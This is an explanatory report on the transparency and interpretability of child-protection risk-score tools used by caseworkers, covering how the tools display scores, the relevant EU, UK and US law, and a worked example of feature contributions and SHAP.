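# Transparency and interpretability of decision-support models for social workers

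## Caseworkers, risk scores and the need for an explanation

A decision-support model is a statistical model that a professional may consult before making a decision. In social work, the best-known examples come from child protection in the United States. Some county agencies there give staff a computer-generated risk score, usually from 1 to 20, when someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect. The score ranks the child by the estimated chance of a later event, typically removal from home within two years, and staff use it to help decide which reports to investigate.

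Caseworkers consult the score when they make or share in the decision. They are frontline social workers, including hotline screeners and their supervisors. They have to decide how much weight to give the score, which is hard without some idea of how it was produced.

### One report, from the hotline to the decision

American agencies handle about four million calls a year, involving a tenth of the country's children, according to *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomized trial of a risk score in Colorado. Agencies cannot visit every family.

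In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a teacher in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, calls the child welfare hotline about a nine-year-old boy who keeps arriving at school hungry and dirty, and whose mother sometimes smells of alcohol. The screener records the allegation, checks the details with the teacher and against official records, and adds anyone else in the household who is relevant to the case. The screener also looks up the names in the county's data warehouse, which joins child welfare files to records from other public services. After these steps, the screener runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) and gets a score. State law lets the county choose whether to investigate reports of this kind. The screener and a supervisor can screen the report in, which sends it for investigation, or screen it out, which closes it without one. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services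 reported more than 80 such decisions a day in an April 2024 research summary.

In Douglas County, a wealthy suburb of Denver, the same call would be handled differently. Unless it was urgent, it would wait until the next morning for a "RED team" (read, evaluate, direct) of at least one supervisor and two caseworkers, who review the previous day's reports and decide by consensus. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzed transcripts of 41 of these meetings, covering 207 reports. The teams spent an average of 12.15 minutes on each report, though some took one minute and others forty. On average, they spent about three minutes on the family's earlier contacts with child protection and the courts, four and a half on the new report, and just under three on initial discussion. The quick cases involved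 families with no history and allegations plainly below the legal threshold. Most cases were less clear, because callers often did not know, or did not mention, the details that would have settled the matter.

### Three tools and what their screens show

Allegheny County has used the AFST since August 2016. It predicts whether a court will order the child removed from home within two years. An earlier version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, but the developers dropped that prediction, partly because a bitter custody dispute could produce a high score.

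*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) lists the inputs of the tool's second version. The developers started with 451 features (pieces of input data, which caseworkers usually call "factors") and selected 126 using LASSO, a regression method that shrinks weak coefficients, many of them to zero. Many of the 126 are ones a caseworker would expect, such as the child's age, the number of reports in the past 90 or 365 days, and the months a parent has spent in the county jail. Others are less obvious, such as the father's age when the child was born, whether Medicaid paid for the delivery, and whether the current call came in the morning. The model also uses the current allegation, recorded as yes-or-no categories like "neglect" and "caregiver substance abuse". The teacher's call would therefore affect the boy's score directly, though only through the categories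 it falls under. The list dates from April 2019, and the county was using a third version by that July.

The 2019 screen showed a score on a horizontal bar running from green at 1 to red at 20. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) includes a scene in which a social worker using the tool clicks a button, sees a red, yellow and green thermometer, remarks that the algorithm rates the case as high risk, and decides to investigate.

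For many reports, the screener sees a label instead of a number. Under the rules in force in April 2024, the label is "high-risk protocol" if the score is 18 to 20 and there is a child under 16 in the household, and "low-risk protocol" if the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven. If the nine-year-old is an only child and scores 12, the screener sees the low-risk label, but if he has a four-year-old sister and the score is still 12, the screener sees the number. The score is the highest of any child on the report, so it may belong to a sibling whom the teacher never mentioned.

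The research group behind the AFST, led by Rhema Vaithianathan at Auckland University of Technology, built two similar tools in Colorado. Both predict removal within two years. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) describes a model with 460 features. Of these, 218 concern public benefits, 155 the family's child welfare history, 51 age and gender, and 10 active cases. The remaining 26 cover who is on the current report (how many alleged victims, how many parents) but not what the caller alleges. The model also leaves out parents' criminal records, which the RED team reads.

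The other Colorado tool was tested in Grimon and Mills's trial, which took place in Larimer County, according to Allegheny County's summary. It too omits the current allegation, along with race, ethnicity and disability. Trainers there warned caseworkers that, as a result, a child with no history may score low even when the caller clearly describes sexual abuse, which state law requires the county to investigate. They also warned that a child with a long history may score high when the caller describes nothing that meets the legal definition of maltreatment.

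Douglas County's screen shows the score on a dial on the left and a chart of predicted removal rates across the whole scale in the middle. Larimer County's screen lists a score for each child, gives the household's highest score the most prominence, and puts the predicted chance of removal in the bottom left corner. Teams in both counties discussed the 1-to-20 score and seem to have ignored the percentages.

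The risk score is a rank. The developers sort children by predicted risk and divide them into twenty equal groups, so each score covers the same share of children, but risk does not rise equally from one score to the next. In Larimer County, the predicted chance of removal is below 0.5 percent at a score of 1, 14 percent at 15 and 48 percent at 20. The last five steps add about two and a half times as much risk as the fourteen before them. In Douglas County, at the time of Eiermann and colleagues' recordings, every score below 9 meant a chance under 5 percent, and a 20 meant 35 percent. In Allegheny County, about 55 percent of cases scoring 20 in the 2019 test data ended in removal, but the developers tested the model only on reports that the county had already chosen to investigate. A score of 20 therefore means a different risk in each county, and in both Colorado counties a child who scores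 20 will more likely than not stay at home.

Removal is also a decision by an agency and a court, not a measurement of harm, and some children suffer harm that nobody discovers. The county's current web page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, blurs this distinction by describing the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". A caseworker who took that description literally would misread the score.

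### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

Transparency is the availability of information about a model's purpose, data, workings, performance and use. Interpretability is how well a given person can understand why the model gives the outputs it does. An agency can have much of one and very little of the other, though people often use the two words interchangeably. Allegheny County, for example, published its 2019 feature list and offered the weights to anyone who asked. Yet screeners interviewed for a 2022 study did not know what data went into the score, according to the county's own summary of the study.

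The "given person" in that definition matters because a model that a statistician can interpret may not be interpretable to a caseworker. In Douglas County, the developers tried a more complex method, XGBoost, which predicted somewhat better, but they kept LASSO because it was easier to deploy and interpret. It is easier to interpret for a statistician who has the coefficients, but the RED team's screen shows none of them. Some caseworkers in the recorded meetings said they did not know which records the tool used.

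An explanation is an account, given to a particular person, of why a model produces its output. A global explanation describes the model's behavior across all cases. For example, most of the Larimer County model's predictive power comes from the household's past involvement with child protection. A local explanation concerns one case. It might be that the boy scored 16 mainly because of two reports in the past three months, while the absence of any earlier placement lowered his score. Methods such as SHAP produce local explanations by dividing a prediction among its features. A global explanation cannot replace a local one, because past involvement may be the main factor in the model overall but contribute almost nothing to the score of a family with little such history.

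As developers and evaluators describe them, none of the three screens lists the factors behind a score. Caseworkers in these counties have had some global explanation through training and documents, but only a number or a label for the individual case. We can therefore learn about scores from what happened after these tools arrived, but little about how caseworkers would use feature-level explanations.

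### What a caseworker would use an explanation for

Suppose the boy's score is 17. The caseworker's most immediate problem is that the number alone doesn't show how relevant it is to whether the boy is safe with his mother tonight. It is very relevant if it is based on a run of recent reports about her, but has little bearing if it is based on old reports about a father who has since moved away.

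Double counting is a subtler problem. Grimon and Mills note that caseworkers could look up nearly everything the Larimer County model used. A team that leans toward investigating because it has just read about four earlier reports may then take a high score as independent confirmation, even though the score comes largely from those same reports. The score can still give a better estimate of where such histories usually lead, but it adds no new fact about the family. Whether caseworkers can treat the allegation in the call as additional information depends on the tool. In Colorado they reasonably can, since the model never used it. The 2019 AFST did use the allegation, so treating it as additional there would count it twice.

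Explanations could also expose errors. In the AFST's first year, a fault led the system to show screeners some incorrect scores. Gaps in the data are harder to notice. The 2019 model set a feature to zero when its data were missing, although many categories had a separate marker for missing data. Its jail features counted only time in Allegheny County's jail. A family that had just moved from another state might therefore get a score that was too low. A caseworker who knew about the move and could see that "no jail history" had lowered the score could give that factor less weight.

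Caseworkers also need explanations to justify their decisions, because a score alone is a poor reason to give a colleague who disagrees. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (2020), a survey of research on child welfare in the United States, reports that caseworkers who use algorithms daily stress that they need to be able to explain them to each other and to policymakers.

A supervisor has to judge whether a caseworker had good reasons for departing from a score, and whether the team's departures follow a pattern, which requires both the local explanation for the case and a view across many cases. An auditor mostly needs global information, because an explanation of a single score can't reveal differences in accuracy between groups. The 2019 AFST, for example, ranked Black children slightly less accurately than other children. Given one child who was later removed and one who was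 not, it ranked the removed child higher about 74 percent of the time among Black children and 77 percent among others.

A family would want to know which records the agency used, whether they are correct and how to dispute them, in words that assume no knowledge of the system. At present it has few people to ask. In Larimer County, a family whose report the team screens out often never learns that anyone reported it. If the team screens the report in, the investigator who visits has not seen the score. Douglas County's staff debated at length whether investigators should see it. An investigator sent out because of a high score might not understand why a mild allegation had led to a visit, but seeing the score might interfere with the investigator's clinical judgment, and the county decided to withhold it. *Guidance for developing data analytics tools*, British government advice for children's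 services, says the first step is to map every group who will use a tool or be affected by it. That seems the right place to start for explanations, since one display is unlikely to serve all of these groups.

### "Informs" is a matter of degree

Every agency with such a tool insists that it supports human judgment rather than replacing it. This is formally true in all three counties, but they differ considerably in how much work it takes to disagree with the score.

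Douglas County gives the score a relatively light role. During a four-week trial, its teams at first saw the score before discussing a report, and later saw it only after making a preliminary decision. Staff had worried that seeing a high score first would lead a team to screen the report in without further thought, and the county settled on showing the score last. Even so, it planned for managers to review cases in which a team wanted to screen out a report with a high score. In Larimer County, teams could choose to consult the score after hearing the allegation but before deciding.

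Allegheny County goes further at the extremes. When a report falls under the high-risk protocol, the software sets the decision to "screen in" by default. A supervisor can override this, but the 2019 rules required a written justification for doing so. The county says supervisors override defaults regularly, but the rule still changes who has to give reasons. For a score in the middle, the screener must make a case for either decision. For a score of 19 with a young child in the home, the investigation goes ahead unless someone argues against it, and that person has less information than the screen gives for a middle score, because it shows only a label, with no number or list of factors.

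How many families this affects is a policy choice, separate from the model. In 2019 the developers put 24 percent of reports under the high-risk protocol and 4 percent under the low-risk one. The low-risk protocol then required a score of 10 or less and no child under 12. By 2024 the county had widened it to include scores up to 12 and children as young as seven.

### How many agencies use such models

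Few child welfare agencies use predictive analytics. StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*, from August 2026, puts adoption at "only a handful" of agencies. Eiermann and colleagues say that many counties use it, including most major metropolitan areas, but they cite works from 2018, 2020 and 2024, and the lower figure fits better with the few places that anyone names. Allegheny County's 2024 summary lists Los Angeles County and, in Colorado, Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas counties. The sources may disagree partly because they count different things as algorithms. About two thirds of states use a version of Structured Decision Making, a risk checklist that caseworkers fill in by hand, and most agencies still depend on manual tools of that sort, according to *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) from the Administration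 for Children and Families (ACF), the federal agency that awarded the new grants.

The number may grow. OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026), a federal notice, lists eight states, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation as sites for pilots of predictive models. Each receives roughly $600,000 for three years of work, planned to start on September 30, 2026. Only some of the pilots concern hotline calls; others concern foster placements or aim to reduce caseworkers' paperwork.

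Software that transcribes a home visit or summarizes a case file can also influence a decision, but it does not estimate the chance of a future event, and a caseworker can check its output against the visit or the file. Surveys of "AI" in social work can easily count both kinds of software together. The Local Government Association's *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (2026), a survey of English councils, asks whether children's services use AI "for any work, tasks or processes", so a council that uses only a note-taking tool could truthfully answer yes.

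## What the law and professional rules require

How much a parent can find out depends partly on whether the law treats a risk score as informing a decision or making it. European data protection law gives its strongest right to an explanation only for decisions a machine makes alone. The EU's newer AI Act also covers decisions people make with a machine's help, but only for certain uses, which may not include child protection. American courts have mainly asked what the state took away from someone and whether it gave proper reasons.

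### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. If Allegheny County were in Europe, the county would be the deployer, and the research group that built its tool would probably be the provider.

Article 13 of the amended Act requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply correct and clear instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, what might reduce that accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups. An agency could therefore expect to be told that a score predicts removal from home, and a provider that described it as the likelihood of harm would find that hard to defend. The duty to explain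 individual outputs is looser, because the instructions must cover the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A provider whose tool shows only a number may therefore have nothing to describe.

That information goes to the agency. Article 14, on human oversight, is more relevant to the caseworker. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it are "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output), interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) paraphrases this as a requirement that overseers should be able to do these things. The article is a little weaker than that, because it governs how the provider supplies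 the system and doesn't oblige anyone to check whether a particular overseer can interpret a particular score. It also doesn't specify who the overseer is, so an agency could give that role to a manager or a data team, and the screener who reads the score might have no oversight role.

Article 26 requires the agency itself to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. The competence requirement is the closest these articles come to requiring that staff understand the system, but Article 26 sets no standard for it, so an agency could argue that a short course was enough. The agency must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make decisions about them or to help make them. A recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that this notice should include the system's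 purpose, the type of decision and the person's right to an explanation.

Article 86 gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision does not have to be fully automated, so a caseworker's decision can qualify. But explaining the score's role in a decision is different from explaining how the model produced the score. An agency could truthfully reply that the team read the allegation and four earlier reports, saw a high score and decided to investigate. That reply might well satisfy the article without naming any of the model's factors.

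### Is child protection scoring high-risk?

European agencies have built tools of this kind. In *Protecting Children from Maltreatment with the Help of Artificial Intelligence*, the Swedish legal scholar Katarina Fast Lappalainen describes several, including a model that was ready for use in Gladsaxe, Denmark, in 2018 and a tool that the Swedish municipality of Norrtälje launched in 2020 to analyze referrals. She notes that many such projects have since ended.

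Annex III of the AI Act, which lists high-risk uses, does not mention child protection. The nearest entry, point 5(a), covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for "essential public assistance benefits and services", or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) count social services among these, but their examples are social assistance, employment and training services, housing support and childcare. They describe essential services as ones that people apply for or receive, and that they need to participate fully in society or improve their standard of living, whereas a family under a child protection investigation has not applied for a service.

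There is also a reasonable argument on the other side. The guidelines classify a system that ranks eligible people for scarce hours of home care as high-risk. They also classify a system that flags benefit applications for a human to investigate as high-risk, because the flag itself can bring scrutiny and delay. Using a score to decide which families to offer a home visitor or a parenting program is very similar to the home-care example. Using a score to choose which reports to investigate fits point 5(a) less easily, since the family gains no service from being chosen, at least at first. Point 5(a) most likely covers a tool for rationing family support but not one used only to screen reports, even if both run on the same model.

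Two other entries come close to covering such tools. Point 5(d) covers the classification of emergency calls, and the Commission's *Essential Services* page includes tools that only alert a human call-taker. But this entry concerns emergency first response, whereas the Allegheny tool helps with reports that the county may lawfully decline to investigate. Point 6(a) covers predictions that someone will become the victim of a crime. The European Commission cites domestic violence tools that analyze social services records along with police reports, but it links this entry to police and courts. A child protection agency might therefore fall under it when working for the police, but probably not when working on its own account.

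A use on the list is not exempt merely because caseworkers make the final decision. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but a system that profiles individuals never qualifies, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *High risk AI systems*. Using a family's records to predict whether a child will be removed from the home is almost certainly profiling, although profiling alone does not put a use on the list.

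The Act also bans some social scoring. AEQUITAS, a European research project on fairness in AI, held a workshop on a hypothetical hospital tool for flagging abused or neglected children. The participants concluded that the tool was not banned social scoring, partly because it would use medical data in a medical setting. They also concluded that it did not directly affect people in the areas Annex III covers. A county that combines jail and benefits records with child welfare files could not rely on the argument about medical data. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices give a child protection example of banned scoring, in which an agency scores families on parents' behavior in many unrelated settings and removes children over lapses as minor as missed medical appointments. The ban in that example depends on the agency's grossly disproportionate response, so it doesn't follow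 that every such score is banned. Still, given that example, it is odd that the later draft on high-risk systems has no child protection example under point 5(a).

The European Commission published the high-risk guidelines as a draft on May 19, 2026. They are not binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. An amending regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, days before the original deadline of August 2, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the regulation postponed the duties for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027. The date for Article 86 is less certain, because the article sits outside the chapter on high-risk systems and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*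 gives its original date as August 2, 2026. But the right it grants exists only in relation to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them do not apply until December 2027, so a parent who invoked it earlier would probably fail.

### When a score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 15(1)(h) gives them the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. An agency might assume that neither provision applies if its caseworkers make the final decisions.

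The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made that assumption less safe in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German company that calculates people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused someone credit after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as quoted in Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, only the lender would have to give an explanation, and it would lack the information about the score that SCHUFA held.

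SCHUFA concerned a private contract and a score from an outside company, so we can only infer how it applies to a child protection agency. The test depends on what people do with a score, so the American counties would fare differently from each other. Douglas County's teams reach a preliminary decision before they see the number, and it would be hard to show that they draw strongly on it. Allegheny County's default under the high-risk protocol is more likely to count as a decision under the test. A European agency with that rule would want evidence that its supervisors override the default often, and for good reasons. Awkwardly, the more useful caseworkers find a score, the stronger the case that the score is the decision.

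If Article 22 applies, the agency needs a legal basis for automated decisions. For a public body, this is normally a statute that includes safeguards for the people affected.

### What an explanation must contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) (C-203/22), the CJEU considered what explanations must contain. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit insufficient. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that showed very good credit standing and told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". This information appeared to contradict the refusal and did not explain it.

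An expert for the Austrian court thought that CK should get the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted her to get a list of scores covering the six months before and after hers. The CJEU, however, held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The company had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that CK could understand which of her personal data it had used and how. It also had to explain the difference between the score she was shown and the one that led to the refusal.

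The Court also suggested that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For example, a family might be told that the score would have been 12 instead of 18 without the two most recent reports. This is much easier to read than a list of factors with weights, but the Court did not require it.

A company cannot refuse an explanation merely because it would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. It must give the disputed material to a regulator or court, which then balances the interests. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. In child protection, the harder conflict would be over other people's data, since a household's score may draw on a former partner's records. The GDPR also lets national law restrict these rights to protect the person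 concerned or others, including children.

According to the CJEU's press release, the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. In practice, the judgment regulates the explanation's content and form but doesn't require anyone to check whether CK, the person affected, understood it. Only she has the right to an explanation, so the judgment doesn't entitle the employee who has to act on a score to one.

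A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, argues that Article 86 of the AI Act may have limited practical effect because this GDPR right overshadows it. That seems plausible for credit scores. Article 86 could matter more for child protection because it covers the ordinary case in which a caseworker considers a score among other factors and then decides, provided that the use is in Annex III.

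### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Under these, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. If a significant decision is solely automated, the organization must give the person information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act permits more automated decisions than Article 22 did, though it keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records, which are common in child protection files.

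Parliament did not define "meaningful", but ministers can specify by regulation what counts. British courts may take SCHUFA into account but need not follow it. A caseworker who reads the whole referral and could easily decide against the score is plainly involved. It is less clear how a court would treat a caseworker who has the authority to disagree but does not know what the score is based on.

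A parent can ask for personal data whether or not a decision was automated. The Data Protection Act 2018 allows a social work agency to withhold data if disclosure would be likely to prejudice its work by causing serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. A separate exemption covers data about child abuse when a parent asks on a child's behalf and disclosure would not be in the child's best interests.

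The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard sets out what public bodies should publish about a tool, including its purpose, its data and the role of human decision-makers. Central government departments must use it for tools that significantly influence decisions about the public. It is only a recommendation for local councils, which run children's social care in England. The government's advice on developing data analytics tools for children's services is also only a recommendation. Even a complete record would describe the tool in general, without explaining an individual family's score.

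Equality law sets a firmer requirement. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that a police force had breached its equality duty by not doing enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex, and that the manufacturer's commercial secrecy did not excuse this. A council that bought a risk model would have the same duty, so it would need to know how accurate the model was for different groups, regardless of what it told its caseworkers.

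### The United States

No federal statute gives American parents a right to an explanation of a risk score. The Constitution requires due process when the state deprives a person of liberty or property, and the leading cases about algorithms in social services concern cuts to disability care.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities challenged Idaho's use of a formula to set their Medicaid budgets. Some budgets had fallen sharply, and the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the cuts because the state's notices had not properly explained them. The following year the trial court held that the tool itself was unreliable enough to violate due process.

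Arkansas replaced nurses' discretion over home-care hours with an algorithm in 2016, and many people lost hours. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld an order halting the change because the state had probably failed to notify the public properly before adopting the new method. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, a federal case over the same program, the judge found fault with the notices sent to people who were losing care.

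These rulings help parents under investigation less than people whose care hours are cut, because an investigation doesn't take away a benefit the family already had. In *Watterson v. Page* (1993), a federal appeals court held that parents have no constitutional right to be free from child abuse investigations. Removing a child does interfere with a fundamental liberty, so it entitles the parents to a hearing. By then, however, the dispute is about what investigators found in the home, and the score that led to the investigation may never come up.

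Colorado's law is especially relevant because Douglas and Larimer counties are both in the state. The legislature passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the governor signed the new law, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, and it will apply to decisions made from January 1, 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by the company xAI delays it. The law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions, even if they don't make those decisions alone. Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* lists its main duties as notice before use, a plain-language explanation, a chance to correct data and meaningful human review.

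Colorado's law applies only in certain "covered domains", so child protection hotline screening would have to fit within one of them (Greenberg Traurig, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*). Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). The attorney general must also adopt rules on the law's disclosure requirements by January 1, and these could settle how much detail an explanation needs.

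### Professional codes

Social work codes place duties on the caseworker. Social Work England, the profession's regulator, makes social workers accountable for their decisions and requires them to record how they reached them. A record that gave only a risk score would explain little about how the social worker reached the decision. In the United States, the National Association of Social Workers' code of ethics requires members who use technology in their services to have the knowledge and skills to do so competently. This requirement was written largely for remote counseling and electronic communication, but its wording is broad enough to include risk scores.

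These codes place more responsibility on the individual than the statutes do. The AI Act requires an agency to train the people who oversee a system, whereas the American code makes social workers responsible for their own competence. Neither code gives social workers a right to demand information from the employer or the developer, so a caseworker can be held responsible for a decision that relied on a score nobody would explain to her. Many American hotline screeners are not members of the association, and its code binds them only if their employer or state licensing board adopts it.

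### A family screened in after a score of 18

Take the teacher's report about the nine-year-old boy again. A caseworker sees a score of 18, thinks the allegation alone is borderline, and screens the family in. (In Allegheny County she would see the high-risk label and no number.)

In the EU, if the tool counts as high-risk, the social worker could from December 2027 point to her agency's duty to follow the provider's instructions and to train whoever oversees the system. If she is the one overseeing it, the system must let her disregard the score. She could reasonably ask what the model predicts, how accurate it is and where it is known to fail. She could not insist on knowing why this child scored 18 unless the tool already produces that information. In the UK, her professional duty to record her reasoning gives her a good argument for asking, but no statute obliges the council to answer.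 American law gives her no specific grounds for asking, so what she learns depends on the county's training and on whatever the developer has published.

The boy's mother has more rights, although most of them are conditional. Under the GDPR she can ask for the personal data that the agency holds about her, which may include the score to the extent that it concerns her. The score is formally her son's data, and the agency might object to her requesting it on his behalf while it is investigating her. If the caseworker drew strongly on the score, the mother can also ask for an understandable explanation of which data the model used and how. Otherwise, she must rely on Article 86, which would entitle her to an explanation of the score's role in the decision, provided that Annex III covers the tool. Both rights to an explanation may depend on how the caseworker reasoned during a few minutes at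 the hotline, which the mother would struggle to prove.

In the UK the mother can make a similar request for her data, subject to the exemptions for social work and child abuse records. She is entitled to the extra information about automated decisions only if the caseworker's involvement was not meaningful. If the caseworker found the allegation borderline and then weighed it against the score, that involvement would probably count as meaningful, and the mother would be left without an explanation of the score of 18.

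In the United States, federal child welfare law requires the investigator to tell the mother at first contact what the allegations are. It does not require the investigator to mention a score. If the same call came in Colorado after January 1, 2027, and the new law covered hotline screening, the agency would have to show her much more. The caseworker's view that the allegation was borderline would then count in the mother's favor, because it suggests that the score materially influenced the decision.

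## What a feature contribution says about a risk score

A caseworker who asks why a child scored 18 usually wants to know which facts in the family's records raised the score, and by how much. The standard answer is a list of feature contributions, which show how much each feature raises or lowers the prediction for that case compared with a baseline. For the simplest models, a caseworker could work out the list on paper. More complex models need a method such as SHAP, which rests on assumptions that don't appear on the screen.

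### Contributions in a simple model

In this invented example, an agency uses logistic regression with four features to predict whether a child will be removed from home. The model multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds the results to a constant called the intercept, which is −3.0 here. The total is the log-odds of removal, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the child will be removed to the chance that the child won't. A total of zero means a 50% chance of removal, and a negative total means a lower chance.

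In this kind of model, a feature's contribution is its coefficient times the difference between the child's value and the average value. The child in this example is an infant whose household has five prior referrals (earlier reports) and receives public benefits, and whose records lack a parent's birth date. Yes-or-no features are coded as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so an average of 0.1 for the infant feature means that one child in ten is an infant.

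| Feature | Coefficient | Average | This child | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior referrals | 0.30 | 1 | 5 | +1.20 |
| Infant | 0.80 | 0.1 | 1 (yes) | +0.72 |
| Public benefits | 0.50 | 0.4 | 1 (yes) | +0.30 |
| Parent's birth date missing | −0.60 | 0.2 | 1 (yes) | −0.48 |

A child with average values for every feature would have log-odds of −2.54, or a probability of about 7 percent. This child's four contributions add up to +1.74, which raises the log-odds to −0.80, or a probability of about 31 percent.

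LASSO models like those in Allegheny and Douglas counties also add up weighted features, so either county could produce exact lists of this kind without special software. The lists would be long, though, because a feature contributes even when the family lacks it. The family's value still differs from the average, so not being an infant, for example, contributes −0.08 to a child's score. Allegheny County's 2019 model would produce 126 entries per child, and a usable screen would have to combine or leave out most of them.

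The −0.48 is probably there because the agency couldn't match the parent to other records and so found less history. A caseworker could easily mistake it for a sign of safety. If the caseworker found and entered the date, the prediction would rise from 31 to 45 percent, even if this led to no new records and nothing in the home had changed.

### The choice of baseline

The agency might instead compare this child with families it already knows well, who average four referrals. The contribution of prior referrals then falls from +1.20 to +0.30. The model, the child and the 31 percent prediction are unchanged, but the starting point rises to −1.64, or about 16 percent. Infancy is now the largest contribution, at +0.72.

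Both lists are correct, because five referrals are a lot for a typical child but fairly ordinary for a family with a long history. A caseworker who reads "prior referrals raised the risk" can't tell which comparison the agency made unless the screen shows it.

This freedom also makes manipulation possible. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier attack known as Fool SHAP, in which an organization picks a biased sample of comparison cases so that a sensitive feature seems to matter less. They achieved a similar effect through routine data preparation, without changing the model. When they grouped exact ages into ranges before computing the explanation, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth for one person in an income dataset. In some cases its rank changed by as many as 20 places. Merging White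 and Black people into a single category could bring the importance of race close to zero. Analysts often group ages or categories for good reasons, so an auditor who saw only the final list of feature contributions would have trouble telling whether the grouping was meant to hide something.

### How SHAP divides a prediction

The coefficient rule stops working when the effect of one feature depends on another. A long history of referrals might matter more for an infant than for a teenager, and then no single coefficient describes it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP for such models. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a group's joint earnings among its members. Here the members are features and the earnings are the difference between the child's prediction and the baseline:

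$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[\,v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\,\bigr]$$

*N* is the full set of *n* features, and φ*ᵢ* is the contribution of feature *i*. *S* is any group of features that leaves out *i*, including the empty group. The value function *v(S)* is the model's average output when only the features in *S* are set to this child's values. The bracket is the change in that average from adding feature *i* to *S*.

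The fraction is a weight: if the child's features are revealed one at a time, it is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With four features, the empty group and the full group of three others each get a weight of 1/4, and each of the six groups of one or two features gets 1/12. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the whole formula is equivalent to averaging the feature's effect over all orders.

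The order matters in the example as soon as we switch from log-odds to percentages. If we reveal the five referrals first, the probability rises from 7 to 21 percent, a gain of about 13 points. If we reveal them last, the other three features have already brought the child to 12 percent, and the referrals add 19 points. The Shapley value averages over all 24 orders and gives referrals 16.3 points, infancy 9.9, benefits 4.2 and the missing birth date −6.7. These add up to the 23.7-point gap between baseline and prediction. (For simplicity, this calculation starts from one imaginary child with average values, whereas SHAP normally averages the output over many real cases.)

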